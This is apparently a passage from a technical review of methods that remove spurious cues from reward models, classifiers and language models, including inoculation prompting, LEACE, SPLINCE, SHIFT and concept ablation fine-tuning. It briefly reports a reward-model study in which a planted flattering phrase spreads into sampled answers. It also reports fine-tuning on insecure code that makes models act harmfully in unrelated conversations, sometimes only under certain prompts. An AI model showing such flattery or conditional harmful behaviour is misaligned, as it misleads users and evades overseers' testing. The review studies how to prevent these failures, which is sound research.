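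In a test that is easier to interpret, Wang and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the preferred answer in 80% of the pairs and in the rejected answer in the other 20%. After training with the ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional version reduced that share to 62.6% and the conditional version to 19.8%.

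This method needs a label for the concept on every example. Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), removes that requirement. It has a language model list the qualities that ought to matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and write pairs of answers that differ in one of them. Crome also trains on pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties, so nobody has to list the spurious cues. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead rewards answers that fit the intention of the prompt. It reports a 3.6% gain in accuracy on RewardBench, but this is a general test of reward models, so the gain does not show how much the influence of any particular cue fell.

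### Naming the cue in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions but keeps the data and the loss the same. During fine-tuning, the developer describes or requests the unwanted behaviour in the prompt, then leaves that sentence out at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in one of two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate this with training answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English at test time.

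In the other *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate CEBaB reviews from 0 to 4, and filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the concepts in the review, which made the pattern easier to learn. The inoculation was a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

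The test reviews had the opposite correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. Wichers and colleagues tried six inoculation prompts and averaged the results over at least 10 training runs. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the correlation had cost. The worst still did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a test prompt that tells the model to consider every rating regardless of category. Prompts that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. The method also beat the alternatives in a second experiment, where the cue was food and the prompts did not list the concepts.

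No training review broke the pattern, so methods that need exceptions, such as DISC and FEAG, would struggle here.

The proposed explanation is that the prompt leaves training with less to teach. If the model already rates ambiance reviews higher because the prompt mentions the pattern, it can fit the data without changing much. Wichers and colleagues express this as

change without the prompt = k × (level the data teaches − level the prompt already produces).

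Here k is the share of the training effect that carries over when the prompt is absent. Suppose ordinary training makes the model rate ambiance reviews 2 points higher, and the prompt alone raises those ratings by 1.5 points before training. With k = 1, a model trained with the prompt would rate them only 0.5 points higher at test time. The formula predicts that prompts with a stronger effect before training will reduce the learned effect more. In the review experiment, the correlation between a prompt's initial effect and this reduction was 0.90. Developers can therefore compare candidate prompts without training a model for each.

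The formula also implies two problems. First, a prompt that exaggerates the pattern could make the trained model rate ambiance reviews too low. Because the test reverses the correlation, such a model would score better on the test than it should. Second, a prompt can suppress something the developer wants to keep. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues trained on answers that were both empathetic and playful. Inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Food and service could interfere in the same way if the prompt "reviews that praise the food" also made the model more likely to predict good service.

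Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, suggest that part of the benefit comes from using a fixed sentence in the training prompts. A model trained with any such sentence, even an arbitrary one, can learn to show the new behaviour only when that sentence is present. When they varied the wording of the inoculation prompts, the wanted behaviour carried over better to ordinary prompts, but so did the unwanted behaviour. This probably doesn't fully explain the restaurant review results, since prompts about food or shoe size were just as fixed and helped much less.

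An inoculated model can also still use the shortcut. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated model at test time that ambiance reviews have higher ratings, it relied on the cue more than a model trained without inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more serious case in GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, and inoculation reduces this in the standard test. But the inoculated model still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. A developer should therefore test an inoculated classifier with varied prompts, especially ones that mention the cue.

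### What each method needs

| Method | Requirements for training | Who identifies the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| FEAG | Feature labels, a way to switch the feature in a text, and some texts that break the correlation | A person, or a tool that lists influential words |
| Causal reward modelling | A concept label for every example | A person |
| Crome | Pairs of answers written by a language model | Nobody |
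| Inoculation prompting | A sentence describing the cue, and a model that follows instructions | A person |

Inoculation prompting is by far the easiest method to try, but checking whether it worked still requires concept labels or edited pairs. Accuracy on reversed data cannot distinguish a model that ignores ambiance from one that now predicts lower ratings for better ambiance. CEBaB's edited pairs could, because they show how far and in which direction the predicted rating moves when only the ambiance changes.

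## What happens when a concept is removed from a language model's representations?

A language model such as BERT turns a text into a vector, and a classifier, often a single linear layer, predicts the label from that vector. Concept erasure changes the vector so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a chosen concept in it. The training texts stay the same. Researchers have tested erasure mostly on short biographies, where the task is to predict a person's profession and the unwanted concept is gender. Most biographies of nurses describe women, so a classifier can learn to treat gender as a sign of the profession.

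### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. It projects every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that give the classifier nothing to work with.
3. It trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and continues until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

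A single round applies the same projection as in the skateboard and person example. One round is rarely enough because a network usually spreads a concept over many directions. When the concept has two values, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors, which represent single words. They used the 7,500 words with the strongest male associations, the 7,500 with the strongest female associations and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated male from female words perfectly before INLP, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. The vectors evidently contain many traces of gender that people wouldn't think to list.

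In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one well-chosen projection protects against linear classifiers about as well as those 35 rounds. They removed the direction between the average vectors of the two groups. This also disturbed the remaining space less, so words kept more of their original neighbours.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that a set of vectors gives linear classifiers no help in predicting a concept if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the concept.

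A linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score for the group's average vector. So if men and women have the same average vector, any linear classifier gives both groups the same average score. The usual losses for training classifiers are convex, so replacing every score with that average cannot increase the average loss. By these losses, a constant guess therefore does at least as well as any linear classifier.

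LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with one formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

- μ is the average of all the vectors.
- W is the whitening matrix, (Σ^½)⁺, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. It rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. The sign ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, so W⁺ undoes the rescaling.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_xz, where Σ_xz holds the covariances between the vectors and the concept labels. For a concept with two values, this is a single direction.

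The formula centres and whitens a vector, finds the part that varies with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. Of the many linear edits that would equalise the averages, LEACE moves the vectors the least, measured by mean squared distance. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. The guarantee is exact for the data used to compute the averages and approximate for new texts.

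LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. It removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors to erase 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

Researchers ran the same test on INLP and LEACE, using BERT's vectors for biographies from 28 professions. The gap in the table is the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies their profession. The two experiments started from slightly different classifiers.

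| Method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9 | 75.2 | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3 | 77.3 | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3 | 78.1 | 0.198 | 0.158 |

LEACE more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the altered vectors, about two thirds of the reduction in the gap disappeared. This is puzzling at first, because a linear classifier should no longer be able to detect gender.

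### What equal averages leave behind

For example, suppose a biography's vector has only two coordinates. The first, g, is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The second, p, is 1 for a professor and −1 for a nurse. Half the biographies describe professors, of whom 90% are men, and the other half describe nurses, of whom 90% are women.

The average man then has g = 1 and p = 0.8, and the average woman has g = −1 and p = −0.8. LEACE's formula replaces p with p − 0.8g and sets g to zero.

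| Biography | Share of data | Second coordinate before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Female professor | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Male nurse | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Female nurse | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

Men and women now both average zero, as the guarantee requires. Among the professors alone, however, men (0.2) are easy to tell from women (1.8). Profession has also become harder to predict. The distance between the two largest groups, male professors and female nurses, has shrunk from 2 to 0.4, so a little noise in the vectors would cause many mistakes.

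He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. Suppose an erasure method hides gender within each profession, so that male and female professors share an average vector m₁, and male and female nurses share m₀. With the proportions above, the average man is 0.9m₁ + 0.1m₀ and the average woman is 0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀. Erasing gender from the whole population requires these averages to be equal. Their difference is 0.8(m₁ − m₀), which is zero only if m₁ = m₀, and then no linear classifier can predict the profession. So when gender and profession are associated, erasing gender from the whole population either destroys the linear profession signal or leaves gender detectable within professions.

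He and colleagues tested this on image vectors by applying LEACE to 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four image models. Information about the erased attribute remained within the classes in every model. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each class of the task. In the biography example, it would delete g and leave p unchanged, so gender would still be predictable, but only through the profession. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, TC-LEACE recovered most of the performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE.

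For debiasing, this is usually the more sensible goal. A developer wants the classifier to treat male and female professors alike, and doesn't need to hide that most professors in the data are men. Ravfogel and colleagues had already moved in this direction in 2020, when their biography experiment trained the gender classifier in each round of INLP on people from one randomly chosen profession.

### Why nonlinear layers may recover the concept

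Two groups can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose texts with a concept have the value −1 or 1 on some coordinate, equally often, and texts without it have the value 0. Both groups average zero, so no linear classifier can use the coordinate. But a network with two ordinary hidden units can compute the coordinate's absolute value, which separates the groups perfectly.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer could still recover gender from their word vectors with 85.0% accuracy after INLP had reduced the linear classifier to chance. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors. One classifier's failure to recover a concept is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

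*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to protect against more classifiers by replacing INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and using the network's gradients to decide how to project each vector. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without ruining the vectors. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form.

This matters less at the last layer of a classifier, where only a linear step follows, than in the middle of a language model, where dozens of nonlinear layers follow. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE before every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the edits one layer at a time, in order, because each edit changes the vectors that reach the next layer.

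They used it to erase part of speech from models that predict the next word. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier method that also equalises averages but does not account for correlations between coordinates. The random control erases arbitrary directions. The last column gives the loss of a predictor based only on word frequency.

| Model | Unchanged | Random | LEACE | SAL | Word frequency only |
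|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The models depend on something that LEACE removes, since erasing random directions makes almost no difference. SAL harms the models far more while erasing the same concept, so much of its effect must be damage to other information. LEACE probably causes some of that damage too, because it leaves Pythia 12B worse than a predictor that ignores context, and that loss seems too large to come from erasing grammatical information alone.

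### The objection: erasure damages the task

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue against erasure methods that use a trained classifier to locate the concept. If gender and profession are correlated, a gender classifier will also use profession features, so projecting out the direction it learns damages both.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a gender classifier can also use profession even when the gender features alone allow perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose the texts closest to the boundary also differ in profession, in the direction the correlation would predict. Tilting the boundary towards profession then puts more space between it and those texts, so training selects the tilted boundary even though it classifies no more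 texts correctly. Each further projection shortens the vectors, and after enough rounds INLP can remove everything in them.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers for which the concept was not useful. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, and words such as "nobody" and "never" often appear in contradictions. They trained the task classifier on examples that all had the same value for negation, so negation could not help predict the label. A good erasure method should not affect such a clean classifier. They then ran INLP on data with correlations of different strengths and kept the classifier frozen.

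On MultiNLI, INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing for every correlation tested, but not when there was no correlation. On two sets of tweets, one with the author's gender as the concept and the other with race, accuracy fell below 60% in the correlated cases. INLP damaged the classifier faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used artificial texts in which the concept was sentence length, so they could change the length and measure the effect on the prediction. When 80% of the labels agreed, they looked at the round where task accuracy first dropped, which is where a developer would probably stop. At that round, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before INLP started. The projection had mixed task and concept features and made a clean classifier depend on the concept.

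Accuracy fell here although the model was not using the erased concept. This result also undermines a popular way of interpreting models, in which researchers erase a concept and take any fall in accuracy as proof that the model was using it.

Ravfogel and colleagues' own results fit the objection. They predicted the sentiment of tweets and varied how strongly sentiment was associated with the author's race. With no association, INLP reduced accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, INLP reduced accuracy from 84% to 67%. Losing the shortcut explains part of that drop, but 67% is well below the classifier's accuracy on balanced data.

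LEACE removes only one direction for gender and does not train a classifier to find the concept, but it would still fail the clean-classifier test in the biography example. A classifier that used only p gave every professor a score of 1. After LEACE, the same classifier gives male professors 0.2 and female professors 1.8, so its score now depends on gender.

### The reply: preserving the task signal

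Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, accept that erasure can harm the task and add a second condition to LEACE. Their method, which later papers call SPLINCE, looks for a projection A with

AΣ_xz = 0 and AΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

The first condition erases the concept z, as before. The second keeps the covariance between the vectors and the task label y unchanged. Among the projections that satisfy both, SPLINCE chooses the one that changes the vectors least.

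In the biography example, LEACE lowers the average professor's score from 1 to 0.36. SPLINCE divides the remaining signal by 0.36, which brings the average back to 1. The male professor now scores 0.56 and the female professor 5. This scaling makes the typical biography easier to recognise, but it also increases the dependence on gender by the same factor.

Holsteg and colleagues prove that their method, SPLINCE, leads to the same predictions as LEACE and SAL if a developer refits the linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). All three methods remove the same directions, and the refitted weights can compensate for any stretching of what remains. SPLINCE has an advantage only when the classifier stays frozen or is refitted with regularisation.

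For the second case, they fine-tuned BERT to identify professors among the biographies, with gender as the concept, and a multilingual model to detect toxic comments, with language as the concept. They gradually strengthened the correlation between concept and label in the training data and tested on data without it. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE began to outperform LEACE and SAL in both average and worst-group accuracy.

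In the frozen case, Llama models continued unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". The aim was to erase gender stereotypes, such as the association of "nurse" with women, while keeping factual gender information, such as that in "waitress". The table gives the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds that the model continues with "he" instead of "she", so a value of 1 means no influence.

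| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods remove the influence of stereotypes and slightly overshoot. SPLINCE keeps more of the factual influence than LEACE but doesn't keep it constant. The multiplier rises by more than half in the two Llama 2 models, which resembles the stretching in the example, and falls by almost a third in Llama 3.

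In a second test, the models had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models. Holsteg and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory of when preserving this covariance is the right goal.

The reply therefore helps with frozen models and strong correlations, but it doesn't recover task information that lies in the erased directions. It also fails if every professor in the data is a man and every nurse a woman, because Σ_xz and Σ_xy then point in the same direction, and no projection can both delete and preserve that direction. In that case, LEACE would delete the whole linear profession signal.

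### Removing features that a person has chosen

When gender and profession agree in every example, labels cannot show which of the two a direction represents. A person who reads the texts often can. SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applies this judgement to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), each of which ideally stands for one concept. SHIFT works as follows:

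1. It trains a profession classifier on a language model's activations, using only male professors and female nurses.
2. It estimates which SAE features have the most influence on the classifier's predictions.
3. A person looks at texts that activate each of these features and marks the ones that concern gender.
4. It switches the marked features off. If feature i has the activation z_i and the direction d_i, this subtracts z_i d_i from the model's activations.
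5. It tests the classifier on data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

Projection changes every vector with a component along the erased direction. Switching a feature off changes only the representations of texts in which that feature is active, so it can be more selective if the features correspond to separate concepts.

With Pythia 70M, a small language model, the original classifier labeled about 62% of the balanced data correctly. Switching off the gender features raised accuracy to about 88%. Retraining the classifier with those features still off raised it to about 93%, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT achieved this with training data that contained no male nurses or female professors.

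### The Spurious Correlation Removal score

SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, turns this procedure into a measure of how well an SAE separates concepts. An automatic ranking replaces the person who chooses the features. The Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) score is

SCR = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

All three accuracies come from balanced test data. If a biased classifier scores 60% and balanced training would have given 90%, a removal that raises accuracy to 80% recovers 20 of the 30 percentage points, for an SCR score of 0.67. A score of 1 means that removal worked as well as balanced training. If gender and profession share features, switching off the gender features also harms profession accuracy, and the score stays low.

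*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) used SCR to test a change in how SAEs learn. Every SAE feature has one direction for detecting its concept and another for adding it to the reconstruction. In ordinary SAEs, these two directions are nearly unrelated for many features, and those features tend to be meaningless. Aligned training forces the dot product of the two directions to be 1 for every feature.

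With dictionaries of about 65,000 features, aligned training gave higher SCR scores than ordinary training on Pythia 160M at every sparsity level. On Google's larger Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training was marginally better when at most about 110 features were active at a time. Above that, aligned training was better, and its lead grew with the number of active features. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be selective, but in their Gemma results it helped more when more features were active, which makes the SAE less selective. Both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

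### How correlated features get mixed

SHIFT and SCR assume that "woman" and "nurse" have separate features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE mixes such features if the developer allows too few features to be active at once.

Mixing correlated concepts in one feature lowers the SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose "nurse" adds 1 to one coordinate and "woman" adds 1 to another, 80% of the texts about nurses concern women, and the SAE may use only one feature per text. A pure "nurse" feature misses the second coordinate in 80% of these texts, so its average squared error is 0.8. A mixed feature that also adds 0.8 to the "woman" coordinate has a squared error of 0.2² in 80% of the texts and 0.8² in the other 20%, or 0.16 on average. Training minimises this error, so it will produce the mixed feature.

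When "woman" and "nurse" are correlated, switching off a sparse autoencoder's "woman" feature leaves most of the gender signal in its "nurse" feature. Switching off the "nurse" feature as well removes the information about profession. The stronger the correlation between two concepts, the more each feature also encodes the other concept, so the method is least reliable for the concepts that developers most need to separate.

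Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data with known features. In one test, the data had five features, with two active on average, and one feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active features recovered all five. They then started an SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and its representations of the other four features each came to include part of the feature they were correlated with. When they made the correlations negative, those four representations included a negative amount of that feature.

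With 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) limited to five active features learned no feature correctly. Its reconstruction error was still lower than that of the correct features under the same limit (2.73 against 4.88), so comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, as developers often do, would have favoured the incorrect features. An SAE allowed 18 active features also mixed features together, but many of its features were correct. Allowing too many active features is therefore safer than allowing too few. Starting with too high a limit and lowering it during training worked, but starting too low and raising it did not.

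Nobody knows the correct number of active features for an SAE trained on a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the SAE's feature directions are to one another, since mixed features share components. In their artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct number. On Gemma 2 2B, small groups of features also detected known concepts best at the number chosen this way. They conclude that most SAEs in common use allow too few active features. However, the artificial features were all perpendicular, while related concepts in a real model may overlap for good reasons.

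### Blocking a concept only during training

All these methods alter the representation while the model is in use, so the concept is also missing when another task needs it. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang et al., 2025) introduces concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes the concept only during training. A developer first finds directions for the unwanted concept, either from SAE features or from the main ways in which fine-tuning changes the model's activations, and a person interprets them. CAFT then projects these directions out of the activations during fine-tuning and removes the projection afterwards.

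While the projection is active, relying on the blocked directions cannot lower the loss, so training does not push the model to rely on them more. Inoculation prompting has a similar aim, but it prompts the model to show the unwanted behaviour during training instead of blocking it.

Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on three tasks. When they fine-tuned a model on insecure code, CAFT reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions about tenfold but didn't eliminate them, and the model did no worse at the training task. The other two were multiple-choice tasks in which an unwanted cue predicted the right answer throughout training. In an earlier version of the work, the method removed the shortcut completely when the cue was gender. When each prompt contained two questions and the model had to learn which one to answer, the method succeeded in only 10 of 16 combinations.

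CAFT doesn't need examples that break the correlation, but it needs a person to recognise the right directions, and it has the same weaknesses as projection. If the "woman" direction also carries part of "nurse", the model can't use that part during fine-tuning. If the cue is present in directions that nobody blocked, the model can still learn it from those.
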